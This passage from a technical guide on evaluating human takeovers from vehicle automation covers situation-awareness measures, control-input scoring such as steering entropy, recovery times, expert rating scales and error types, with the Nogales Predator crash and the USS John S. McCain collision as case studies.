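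Testers can also plant a change and see whether the pilot notices. Gorman and colleagues did something similar in a simulated reconnaissance mission with an uncrewed aircraft, studying how teams coped with obstacles such as a failed communication system. In a live version of the example trial, the testers could switch the radio to the wrong frequency 10 seconds after a takeover. This tests awareness without questioning the pilot or putting anyone in danger.

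The test gives a single yes or no for each pilot. If 14 of 24 pilots notice the wrong frequency, the detection rate is 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 76%. Testers would also need the rate in manual flight for comparison. The result covers only the radio, and a pilot who missed the change may have been watching the ridge, which was the better use of her attention. Testers should therefore plant changes that matter to the takeover when it is safe to do so, and vary them.

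### How closely awareness predicts performance

Awareness is only weakly correlated with performance on average, although testers measure it partly because they expect it to affect how well people perform. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 678 associations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. They conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

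If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that a pilot in the top half for awareness has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. A later meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate positive association across 87 studies. Neither association is strong enough for a tester to predict a particular pilot's performance from an awareness score.

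The dispute over Endsley's more favourable conclusion about SAGAT and SPAM is partly about how to count results. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues criticised Endsley's meta-analysis, which first appeared online in 2019, for giving significant results too much influence. In the example trial, with 24 pilots, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.26, fewer than one in four such trials would produce a significant result, and the correlation in each of those would be at least 0.40. A reviewer who looked only at those trials would conclude that awareness mattered much more than it does.

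The average correlation can also be weak when the relationship is strong but not linear. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) studied 39 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots who flew in groups of four against enemy formations. Groups with more accurate awareness performed better in some respects, as measured by aircraft lost and enemies shot down, but each further gain in accuracy brought a smaller gain in performance.

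The same curve might apply to takeovers. If all the pilots in a trial score between 0.75 and 0.85 for awareness, where the curve is nearly flat, the correlation with performance could be close to zero, even though a pilot who scored 0.35 would be in serious danger. Testers should plot awareness against performance before concluding from a low correlation that awareness does not matter. They should also be cautious about applying this curve to takeovers, because air combat between groups differs greatly from one pilot taking over one helicopter, and 39 pilots make up only nine complete groups of four unless some fly in more than one.

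Mansikka and colleagues measured awareness without pausing the missions, using a method that would suit live trials. After each mission, an instructor replayed it from cockpit video, flight paths and sensor tracks, stopping at critical moments. An interviewer asked the pilots what they had known at each point, and the researchers compared the answers with the recording. Testers could do the same for a takeover but should stop the replay before the ridge comes into view. By the interview, the pilot will also know how the takeover ended, and she may find it hard to separate what she knew at the time from what she learned seconds later.

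### The US Army's experiment on voluntary and forced handoffs

Vogl and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory measured awareness in qualified Army pilots during handoffs. They used SAGAT, SART and eye tracking together, so their study shows what can happen when these measures disagree.

The 24 pilots had an average of about 2,590 flight hours. Each completed four 10-minute blocks on a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks: keeping a moving circle on a target, responding to warning lights, setting radio frequencies and managing fuel. Software could take over any of these tasks when a model estimated that the pilot's workload was too high, and return it when the estimated workload was too low. With voluntary handoffs, the software suggested a change and the pilot decided whether to accept it. With forced handoffs, the software made the change and the pilot could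 not reverse it.

The researchers combined each type of handoff with two displays. The transparent display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handoff, and it let the pilot adjust some of the software's decision rules. The opaque display showed only the switches for each task. Every pilot used all four combinations, in an order that varied between pilots. The simulation froze at random moments for SAGAT questions, and pilots completed SART after each block. The average scores are below, with SAGAT on a scale from 0 to 1 and SART from 1 to 7.

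| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SAGAT comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| SART understanding | 4.46 | 4.22 | 4.33 | 4.43 |

Comprehension was higher with voluntary handoffs, by 0.15 with the opaque display and 0.25 with the transparent one (p < 0.001). Perception was lower, however (p = 0.02), possibly because pilots who were considering a suggestion had less attention left for the warning lights.

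The gap in comprehension scores may depend heavily on which questions were asked. One sample question in the report asked which tasks had been automated at any point in the previous round. A pilot who threw the switches herself would remember this more easily. That knowledge is useful, because losing track of who controls what can cause accidents, but it does not show that she better understood the fuel state or anything else about the flight. Vogl and colleagues do not list all the questions or give separate results for each, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap came from this one.

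No part of SART differed significantly between the conditions. Pilots rated their understanding at 4.33 in the condition with the lowest comprehension score and 4.22 in the condition with the highest. This fits the evidence that people are poor judges of their own awareness. But SART ratings cover the situation as a whole. If most of the comprehension gap concerned the automation switches, the pilots may have been right to rate their understanding about the same. Publishing the scores for each SAGAT question would help settle this.

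The eye-tracking results are also ambiguous. The researchers counted more frequent looks back at the tracking or fuel task as better awareness, and longer looks at a task the software was handling as lower trust. Either interpretation could be reasonable, but a pilot who keeps checking the fuel could be well informed, mistrustful or both. Pilots looked back at the tracking task more often with forced handoffs, but the report's discussion of the handoff results associates more frequent looks with voluntary handoffs.

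For handoff trials, the study supports a fairly narrow conclusion that pilots who approve each handoff seem better able to answer questions about what has been happening, possibly because they remember their own decisions. The study does not provide a recovery time, because the freezes came at random moments instead of at set delays after a handoff. It also combined transfers in both directions, and no pilot had to take over from failed automation. A voluntary handoff is also not always possible, for example when a sensor fails in a valley and there is no time to wait for the pilot to agree.

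### When a combined score points the wrong way

The Army report's summary says that opaque displays produced better comprehension and projection, and it recommends opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. The table supports the finding on comprehension but shows the opposite for projection, where the transparent displays averaged 0.72 and 0.54 and the opaque ones averaged 0.21 and 0.36. The difference is large and statistically significant (p < 0.001).

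The mistake seems to have come from a combined score. Vogl and colleagues had ten measures of awareness: three from SAGAT, three from SART and four from the eye tracker. They used linear discriminant analysis to find the weighted sum of these measures that best separated the conditions. Opaque displays scored higher on this sum, which they took as evidence of better projection and comprehension. But projection had a weight of −2.03, so better projection lowered the score. The high score for opaque displays is therefore consistent with the poor projection in the table.

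Other parts of the report also contradict the summary. The definition of the combined score includes the claim that transparency supports projection. In the conclusion, one sentence states that transparent displays support projection, and the next states that opaque displays do.

The table's column labels may have been swapped. Correcting them would make the projection scores match the summary. It would also resolve a contradiction about workload, because transparent displays made multitasking more efficient according to the table but worse according to the summary. But it would also give the transparent displays better comprehension, which would contradict the summary. No single correction makes everything agree, so testers should not rely on the study as evidence for opaque displays until the laboratory explains the discrepancy. The comprehension result for voluntary handoffs is more reliable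 because the table's averages and the separate comprehension test both support it, although one passage in the report associates forced handoffs with richer comprehension.

Vogl and colleagues reduced the ten measures to seven components and report that they tested these together in their main statistical test. A standard test of seven components with 24 pilots would have 7 and 17 degrees of freedom. The report gives 1 and 23, which a test of a single number per pilot would have, and does not explain how the seven components were reduced to one number. This matters because the sign of each component is arbitrary, so the software may assign high values to either good or bad awareness. Adding the components together can therefore produce a total that does not clearly show whether a high score means good or bad awareness.

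Averaging the three SAGAT scores changes the ranking. Opaque displays average 0.51 with forced handoffs and 0.57 with voluntary ones, while transparent displays average 0.65 with either. The report calls transparent displays with forced handoffs the poorest of the four combinations, but by this measure they tie for best. The average is no more correct than the researchers' sum, since it assumes that perception, comprehension and projection matter equally. One sample projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with flying, so a high projection score may not deserve equal weight.

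Testers who want a combined score should fix its weights before the trial and publish the separate scores beside it. To check that a higher score means better awareness, they should calculate it for an imaginary pilot who answers everything correctly and another who answers everything wrongly. If the second pilot scores higher, the weights have the wrong signs.

The recovery curve in the example trial also needs to be split by level, because it averages answers to questions about all three levels. The score of 0.76 at 15 seconds could come from 0.90 for perception, 0.80 for comprehension and 0.58 for projection. Pilots with those scores would usually know their height and the reason for the last turn, but would often be wrong about whether they were going to clear the next slope. Moens and colleagues advise against combining SAGAT scores across levels, so the testers should plot three curves.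 Each point would then rest on 48 answers instead of 144, so the testers would need more pilots to estimate each curve as precisely as the combined one.

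## Scoring control inputs after takeover

A helicopter pilot who knows where a nearby ridge is can still fly badly after 20 minutes with her hands off the controls. She may move the stick too far and then overcorrect, so the helicopter swings from side to side before it settles. The simulator logs every movement without interrupting her, so control inputs are easier to record than awareness, but they are harder to judge because an abrupt input can be a mistake or exactly what the situation required.

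Cao and colleagues list 17 kinds of quality measure in the 71 papers they reviewed on automated driving, covering safety margins, speed, lane position, steering and braking. The most common statistic, the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, appeared in only 19 papers. Researchers calculated the same measure in different ways and over different periods.

### The scoring window and the pilot's own baseline

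In the example trial, scoring starts when the automation disengages, because the pilot's stick movements do not control the helicopter until then. Any drift between disengagement and her first purposeful input counts against her. A tester interested only in how she handles the stick could start scoring at that input instead.

The scoring window should end well after control has settled, which took up to 40 seconds in one driving study. The example trial scores the first 10 seconds, the next 30, and the last 80 separately, because a single average over the full two minutes would hide a few seconds of poor control among many of ordinary flying.

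Each pilot's scores then need to be compared with the same pilot's manual baseline runs, because pilots differ even without automation. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a hand-flown instrument approach and found that average accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training. Pilots also make errors when they have control throughout. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. According to figures reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 11 of 48 arrival tasks flown by hand, compared with 4 of 48 flown with automation.

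Suppose one pilot's typical height error is 38 feet in manual runs and 40 feet after a takeover, while another's is 15 feet in manual runs and 30 feet after a takeover. The second pilot flew more accurately than the first after the takeover, but only the second pilot did noticeably worse than in their own manual runs.

Testers should compare a pilot's control inputs after takeover with baseline inputs from the matching stretch of the mirrored baseline valley. At 100 knots, a pilot who disengages the automation five seconds later than another is about 260 metres further along the valley when her scoring window starts, and that stretch may be harder or easier to fly.

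### Formulas for the main measures

In these formulas, y is the actual value (of the helicopter's height, for example), r is the value it should have had, and e = y − r is the error at each of N samples.

**Path error** is usually the root mean square (RMS):

RMS error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N]

Squaring makes large errors count for more. It also hides whether the error is constant or variable. A pilot who flies steadily 40 feet too high and one who alternates between 40 feet too high and 40 feet too low both have an RMS error of 40 feet. *Stirring the Pot*, a study of 126 airline pilots, therefore separates constant from variable path errors. The two parts combine as RMS² = (average error)² + (standard deviation of the error)².

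**Overshoot** is how far the helicopter goes past its target. In a climb it is the greatest height reached minus the intended height.

**Settling time** is the earliest time after which the helicopter stays within a set band around the target until the window ends. Briefly entering the band doesn't count, because a helicopter that is still swinging above and below the target height passes through it repeatedly. Testers can set the band's width from the baseline runs.

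**Peak acceleration** is the largest value of √(aₓ² + a_y² + a_z²), where aₓ, a_y and a_z are the accelerations along each axis, excluding the constant 1 g of level flight.

The **control reversal** count is the number of times the stick moves at least a set distance one way and then at least as far back. Testers have to state that distance and how quickly the second movement must follow the first.

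**Minimum safety margin** is the smallest distance to the ground during the window, or the smallest time to impact:

time to impact = distance / closing speed

The time version assumes that the helicopter keeps its current speed and direction, so it can wrongly indicate danger when the helicopter is safely turning around a ridge. Simulating the flight ahead while holding the current bank angle gives a better estimate.

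### Steering entropy, step by step

**Input entropy** measures how unpredictable the operator's control movements are. *Development of a Steering Entropy Method for Evaluating Driver Workload* (Nakayama, Futami et al., 1999) introduced it for cars. When a driver pays attention, recent wheel positions predict the next one well because the corrections are small and smooth. They predict it poorly when the driver looks away, lets the car drift and then jerks it back.

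Boer, Rakauskas and colleagues (2005), in *Steering Entropy Revisited*, give an improved version:

1. Filter out rapid jitter and reduce the log to four samples a second.
2. Take the first 60 seconds of the driver's baseline and find the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ that best predict each wheel position from the three before it: predicted s(n) = b₁s(n−1) + b₂s(n−2) + b₃s(n−3).
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual position to get the prediction errors.
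4. Find the width w for which 60% of the baseline errors lie between −w and +w.
5. Sort the baseline errors into 14 bins: six of width w on each side of zero, and an open-ended one at each extreme. Call the share of errors in each bin P, and raise any share below 0.001 to 0.001 so that one freak movement cannot dominate the score.
6. Apply the same weights and bins to the drive under test, look up P for each of its N errors, and compute H = −(1/N) × the sum of log₂ P.
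7. Score the second 60 seconds of the baseline in the same way, for comparison.

Each error therefore contributes an amount of surprise, measured in bits. An error in a bin that held a quarter of the baseline errors adds 2 bits, and one in a bin at the 0.001 floor adds about 10. (Strictly, H is a cross-entropy, since the errors come from one drive and the probabilities from another.)

Boer and colleagues tested the method on 12 drivers, who followed another car in a simulator with no extra task, while talking on a hands-free phone, and while doing visual tasks in the car. The phone call raised the entropy of their steering (p = 0.009) but did not significantly change its variance (p = 0.85). Boer and colleagues had chosen the sampling rate and bin width partly because those settings separated these conditions well in the same 12 drivers, so the result probably overstates how well the method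 works.

Few researchers have adopted steering entropy, and only one of the papers in Cao and colleagues' review used it. *A Decade of Steering Entropy* suggests that the complicated calculation and the lack of software put people off.

### One trace, three measures

The invented trace below covers two seconds after a takeover in the example trial. The pilot should be holding a steady left turn, which needs little stick movement. Positions are measured from the stick's steady position as percentages of its travel, with left positive. The stick was at zero until time 0.

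To keep the arithmetic simple, the predictions use Nakayama and colleagues' original fixed weights (2.5, −2 and 0.5), which continue the recent trend. The pilot's baseline errors give w = 1.8. The bins on each side of zero hold 30%, 12%, 5%, 2% and 1% of those errors, from innermost to outermost.

| Time | Stick | Predicted | Error | Baseline share of that bin | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
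| 0.25 s | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| 0.50 s | 8 | 10 | −2 | 12% | 3.1 bits |
| 0.75 s | 4 | 12 | −8 | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| 1.00 s | −4 | −4 | 0 | 30% | 1.7 bits |
| 1.25 s | −6 | −14 | 8 | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| 1.50 s | −2 | −5 | 3 | 12% | 3.1 bits |
| 1.75 s | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| 2.00 s | 0 | 1 | −1 | 30% | 1.7 bits |

**Entropy.** The surprises average 3.9 bits, compared with 2.6 for her baseline. Two of the eight errors account for over 40% of the total surprise, so a real score needs far more data. Forty seconds of data would give 160 errors.

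If the stick moves 8% left, 14% right and then 6% left, that makes two **control reversals** with a threshold of 5%, but only one with a threshold of 7%.

The stick's settling time is 1.5 seconds, using a band of 3% either side of zero. The stick also crosses zero just before one second, but it is moving fast and leaves the band again.

All three scores indicate that the pilot moved the stick too far, overcorrected and then steadied. Determining whether the helicopter stayed on its path also requires the path error.

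### Entropy for sticks and remote vehicles

Low entropy can also come from bad driving. Dawson, Cosman and colleagues, in *The Relationship Between Driving Behavior and Entropy*, had an expert driver steer normally, swerve, or grip the wheel rigidly and correct in sudden jerks. On a scale from 0 to 1, jerky steering lowered entropy by 0.14, because a still wheel is easy to predict. Curves raised it by 0.21. The results come from one driver who was acting, but a pilot who freezes at the controls could also produce low entropy. Testers should therefore read entropy together with path error, and compare scores from turns only with scores from other turns.

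A driver steers with one wheel, while a helicopter pilot uses a stick that moves along two axes, a lever for lift, and pedals. Each axis needs its own predictor and bins, because averaging raw movements across the controls could hide erratic pedal inputs when the stick is steady. Many helicopters also let the pilot reset the stick's neutral position, so the log should record stick movement relative to the current neutral.

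Testers should also check the sampling rate. Four samples a second can capture movements of up to two cycles a second, which is enough for drivers. If the baseline runs show that pilots move the stick faster than that, testers should choose a higher rate before they look at any takeovers.

The baseline must use the same flight-control software mode as the flight after takeover. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that even senior airline instructors sometimes struggled to fly straight and level when the software that normally helps with control was degraded. If the sensor fault in the example trial also removes some of the helicopter's stabilisation, the pilot will work the stick harder after the takeover however well she manages the transfer. She should fly her baseline runs with the same stabilisation missing and in the same wind.

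Operators controlling a vehicle over a slow link often make a movement and wait to see the result. Their logs contain long still periods broken by sudden steps, so entropy is not very informative unless the baseline has the same delay. Testers should log inputs at the operator's station, because lost messages can make smooth movements look jerky in logs recorded at the vehicle. Entropy does not suit vehicles steered with on-off buttons, so testers can count corrections and measure the vehicle's path instead.

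### Abrupt inputs, good and bad

The invented scores below are for Pilot A, who pulled up at once, and Pilot B, who looked first. They cover the first 40 seconds after each pilot disengaged the automation. Manual baselines are in brackets.

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| First purposeful input | 2 s | 9 s |
| RMS height error | 85 ft (30) | 34 ft (32) |
| Overshoot | 150 ft (20) | 15 ft (15) |
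| Settling time | 24 s (8) | 9 s (8) |
| Peak acceleration | 0.9 g (0.2) | 0.2 g (0.2) |
| Stick reversals | 11 (4) | 5 (4) |
| Smallest clearance over the ridge | 210 ft (100) | 95 ft (100) |

Pilot A has the better latency but scores worse on nearly every measure of quality. The exception is clearance, though flying higher also has a drawback, because military helicopters fly low partly to stay hidden. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) describes a real experiment in which Gold and colleagues found a similar trade-off in cars. Drivers given more time to take over reacted later but with lower accelerations.

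Pilot A's 0.9 g would have been reasonable with the ridge much closer. Suppose that the crest is 30 metres above the flight path and the helicopter accelerates upwards at a constant rate. To climb a height h in t seconds, it needs an acceleration of:

a = 2h / t²

With 12 seconds left, that is about 0.04 g. With 3 seconds left, it is 0.68 g. A pilot who has 3 seconds and pulls 0.8 g clears the crest, while one who pulls a smooth 0.3 g has risen only 13 metres by then and hits the slope. A score that rewarded low acceleration would rank the crash above the escape. (Real helicopters take a moment to respond, so the true requirement is higher.)

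Testers can allow for this by subtracting the acceleration the pilot needed at the first purposeful input. The pilot with 3 seconds left then has an excess of 0.12 g. Pilot A, who had 18 seconds left and needed only 0.02 g, has an excess of 0.88 g.

The correction can hide a pilot's delay. If a pilot has 20 seconds and does nothing for 17 of them, a hard pull becomes the right input only because the pilot waited. The report should also show latency and the uncorrected acceleration.

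### How long control stays degraded

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied 37 drivers on a virtual motorway in a moving simulator. The automation switched off either every six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. For the first 10 seconds of manual driving, drivers made few steering corrections and their lane position varied little. Corrections then rose sharply, and lane-keeping took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize.

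Steady driving just after takeover can mislead testers. The automation had left the car centred in its lane, and Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control. A trial that scored only those 10 seconds would have recorded the steadiest driving while the drivers were doing the least.

More corrections did not necessarily mean worse driving. Drivers made significantly more of them when the automation switched off on schedule, and their lane-keeping looked slightly steadier, although that difference was not significant.

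Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers' State and Task Performance*, looked for a more exact way to find the settling time than reading it off a graph of five-second averages. For each possible time, they replaced all later data with a single average and fitted a straight line, then chose the time that gave the best fit. In their simulator, 38 drivers did a memory task during automated driving and took over after a 10-second countdown. Average lane position settled after 13 seconds following the easiest version of the task, 17 following the middle one and 22 following the hardest.

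These times could not have been shorter than 10 seconds, because the researchers removed the first 10 seconds of lane-position data before the calculation. The standard deviation of lane position, a different measure from the same drives, settled in under 5 seconds after the two easier tasks and in 10 seconds after the hardest. Speed and following distance had not settled after a minute.

A driver's control can stabilise after takeover and still be poor. The standard deviation of lane position levelled off at 0.3 to 0.5 metres, while Melnicuk and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.3 metres as typical of normal driving. Without a manual drive for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the excess came from the takeover and how much from the simulator.

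*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports the shortest times, based on 704 takeovers by 58 drivers on simulated city roads. Steering variability settled about 8 seconds after the takeover, and speed after 8 to 10. The study counted a measure as settled once it no longer differed significantly from any later interval. The last interval began at 12 seconds, so the study could not have detected a slower recovery. With five-second intervals, speed appeared to settle after 2 seconds, when drivers had finished braking, and then changed again as they accelerated.

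Gruden and colleagues also describe experiments with much longer times. Drivers in three studies by Kim and colleagues said "stable" when they felt fully in control, which took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. In an experiment by Zhang's team, about a quarter of drivers were outside their lane for more than 10 seconds of each minute, and this continued for over five minutes. The example trial could not detect an effect that long, because its pilots return control to the automation three minutes after the request.

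A helicopter trial can avoid most of these problems by defining recovery against each pilot's own manual error. Testers could calculate the RMS path error over successive five-second stretches and find when it falls to within a stated margin of that baseline and stays there. Pilots who have not recovered when the window closes are censored, like those who never respond to a request.

Evidence from aircraft covers the errors pilots make after the autopilot disconnects more than how long those errors last. Halldale reports an analysis at one large airline in which 30% of pilots used excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The article's summary gives no duration for these movements and no comparison with approaches flown entirely by hand.

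The automation can also leave the pilot with an aircraft that is harder to fly than it seemed. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which ice slowly built up on the aircraft while the autopilot pushed the nose down to compensate. Eight of 20 airline pilots noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Van den Eijkel and colleagues warn that disconnecting an autopilot that is counteracting a fault can make control suddenly worse. A trial should therefore log what the automation was doing to the controls at the moment of disengagement, because a pilot who takes over from a strong correction may need to make a strong first input.

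### Systems steered by orders

Testers can score an operator's orders when there are no stick movements to measure, such as when the operator chooses a route on a map, approves a plan or tells a group of drones where to search.

The simplest measure is whether the operator's first order was correct. Before the trial, experts list the acceptable orders for each situation, using only the information the operator will have at that moment. "Stop" is a safe first order for most ground vehicles, though not for fixed-wing drones, which cannot stop in flight. A ground vehicle operator could therefore score perfectly by always stopping, so testers can mark such orders as safe but unhelpful.

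Evaluators can also count how many orders the operator cancels or contradicts within a set time, such as 15 seconds. An operator who sends a vehicle left and then right six seconds later probably acted before understanding the situation. Reversals that follow new information should not count, since it then makes sense to change the plan. Some operators habitually give provisional orders, so this measure needs a manual baseline too.

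The quality of the chosen plan is harder to score. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a University of Virginia experiment in which pilots of an uncrewed surveillance aircraft responded to simulated cyberattacks. They chose among recovery options that traded quality against time lost from the mission, then recorded their reasons and confidence. The published summary gives no results, but a handoff trial could use the same trade-off.

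Suppose a drone's navigation fails and the operator takes over. Commanders have agreed beforehand to award 90 points for a full recovery and 70 for a quick detour, and to deduct 5 points for each minute the operator takes to decide. An operator who chooses the full recovery after four minutes scores 70, and one who chooses the detour after one minute scores 65. If the penalty were 10 points a minute, they would score 50 and 60. Because the penalty can change which operator scores higher, testers have to set it before the trial. They should also report each operator's choice and decision time separately.

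### Expert ratings

An expert can judge things that formulas don't measure, such as whether a hard turn was necessary. Naujoks and colleagues developed the take-over controllability rating (TOC-Rating), which trained raters use to score videos of drivers. The rater considers the most serious possibility first, then less serious ones.

| Rating | What the rater saw |
|---|---|
| 10 | A collision, leaving the road or loss of control |
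| 7 to 9 | Danger to the driver or others |
| 4 to 6 | Driving errors, such as braking too hard or crossing a lane marking |
| 2 to 3 | Imprecision, such as jerky steering |
| 1 | No fault |

The rating covers the driver, the automation and the situation together. If the warning comes so late that the driver has to brake hard, the rater still records an error. This makes sense when deciding whether the whole system is safe, but it would be unfair as a score for the driver. A helicopter trial could use two ratings, one for the handoff and one for the pilot's handling given the time available.

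Naujoks and colleagues measured agreement between raters with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the first test, five raters scored 45 videos on the ten-point scale, and their average kappa was 0.44. After the researchers revised the coding sheet, two of the five rated the same videos again and reached 0.88 for the five categories in the table.

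That second figure is probably too high for ordinary use, since both raters had seen the videos before. Three other raters then scored 66 new takeovers and reached 0.67, just above the 0.6 that Naujoks and colleagues recommend as a minimum. In 6 of the 66 cases, the ratings differed by more than three points, enough for one rater to record a minor imprecision and another to record danger.

The ratings were more closely related to how well drivers drove than to how quickly they responded. The ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum sideways acceleration, but only 0.22 (not significant) with the time taken to put a hand on the wheel.

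Pilots would need a different coding sheet. The TOC-Rating marks a one-handed takeover as imprecise, for example, but a helicopter pilot normally has one hand on the stick and the other on the lift lever. Naujoks and colleagues train raters for about three hours, then check them for two hours on around ten videos. In the example trial, the testers could mix clips from manual baseline runs with clips from takeovers and cut out the alarm so that raters do not know which they are watching.

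Test pilots rate aircraft on a ten-point scale that George Cooper and Robert Harper published in 1969. After flying a defined task, the pilot answers in turn whether the aircraft was controllable, whether adequate performance was possible with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft was satisfactory without improvement. A rating of 1 is best, and 10 means the pilot lost control during part of the task.

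Pilots use the Cooper–Harper scale to rate the aircraft, not a particular takeover as the TOC-Rating does, so a pilot who took over badly may still be right to give the helicopter a good rating. In a handoff trial, the scale can show whether the helicopter itself becomes harder to fly after the automation disengages, if pilots rate the same task in manual runs and after takeovers. Agreement between pilots is harder to interpret than agreement between people rating videos, because each pilot rates a different flight. If two pilots give ratings of 3 and 6, they may have judged differently, or one may have had a harder flight.

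## Counting errors and defining a failed handoff

Scores for control inputs would miss Pilot C's wrong switch, so testers count errors separately, using a list of error types written before the trial. Each type needs a sign that can be seen in a log or a video. A note that "the pilot seemed confused" doesn't meet the standard set by Wojton and colleagues, who want measures of human-machine teams to be quantitative and, if possible, objective.

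### Seven types of error

| Error | Observable sign in the example trial |
|---|---|
| No response | No purposeful input within 20 seconds, and no other error that explains the silence |
| Wrong belief about who has control | The pilot steers while the automation is engaged, lets go while it is disengaged, or says something about control that the mode log contradicts |
| Wrong mode | The logged mode is not one that suits the situation |
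| Controls not matched to the vehicle's state | At the moment of transfer, a lever, switch or stick position commands a change that nobody intended |
| Skipped step | A required step is missing from the log and the video |
| Wrong action | The pilot uses a control that belongs to none of the acceptable responses, or moves the right one the wrong way |
| Taking control when none was needed | The pilot disengages the automation without a request, and a replay with the automation left on stays within the safety margin |

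A pilot who takes over after a false alarm has responded correctly to the request, so testers should count the event as an alarm error. The automation can also make other errors, such as re-engaging without a command. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing calls for measuring how often a system performs unintended tasks, and testers should include such errors in that count.

One takeover can contain several errors. The testers should record each one with its time, but count the takeover as a failure only once.

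Sorting errors by type matters because different errors can have the same result. In August 2006, the pilot of an MQ-1 Predator drone tried to retract the landing gear, pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine, according to the US Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. Three months earlier, a larger Predator's engine had shut down because a lever was in the wrong position when control moved to another console. Counting only outcomes would put both errors in the same category, engine shutdowns. Designers could prevent the first by moving or guarding the switch, but that would not prevent the second.

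### Nogales, 2006

The larger aircraft was a Predator B that US Customs and Border Protection used to watch the Mexican border. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a camera operator. On the pilot's console, one lever controlled the fuel. The engine ran with the lever forward and shut down with it in the middle. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. If the camera console took over the aircraft, its iris lever became the fuel lever.

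The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the events of April 25, 2006. These times come from its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The pilot takes over from a colleague; some time later, his console freezes |
| 03:32:57 | He switches control to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | The fuel lever is in the stop position |
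| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video from the aircraft |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground near Nogales, Arizona |

The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching and to have a pilot in each seat. He said he was in a "hurry" and did not use it. He had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed the training modules on handovers.

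The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician who heard it thought a satellite link had dropped out. The technician recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), that console had not frozen, and a quick diagnosis should have allowed the pilot to restart the engine. A Coast Guard crew had restarted theirs in 2004 after a similar shutdown.

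The Nogales crew instead switched off the ground transmitter. The aircraft was supposed to respond to a lost link by climbing to 15,000 feet and following a programmed route. Without engine power, it glided down until the station could no longer reach it, and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring no one. The crew's last decision was therefore a handoff from people to automation that could not do what they expected.

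Control moved when the pilot switched it, so a trial that measured only response latency would have counted the handoff as a success despite the problem.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait before dawn. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and manage the ship's speed at the same time, so he ordered the next station, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. The lee helm also took over the steering, and nobody noticed.

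The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) list the transfers.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm takes the steering, and the rudder moves to the centre |
| 05:20:47 | The lee helm takes the left (port) throttle |
| About 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 05:22:04 | The lee helm takes the right (starboard) throttle |
| 05:22:07 | After an order to slow down, only the left propeller slows |
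| 05:23:01 | Aft steering, a backup station, takes the steering |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes it back |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helm matches the throttles |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes the steering again, with the rudder order at 33 degrees left |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collide |

The steering worked throughout, but for 142 seconds it was controlled from a station whose operator did not know he had control. The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder against the current, so the ship began to turn left when the rudder centred. Slowing only the left propeller made it turn faster, into the tanker's path, and ten sailors died. The official count of steering transfers is uncertain, because the Navy calls the last one the fifth but its timeline lists only four.

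The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) explains that the McCain was in a backup steering mode, which let any station take the steering without the helm's agreement. The Singaporean report also says that transferring throttle control to another station unlinked the throttles, which the lee helmsman did not realise, and that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had actually failed. According to NTSB findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, nobody pressed an emergency button that would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

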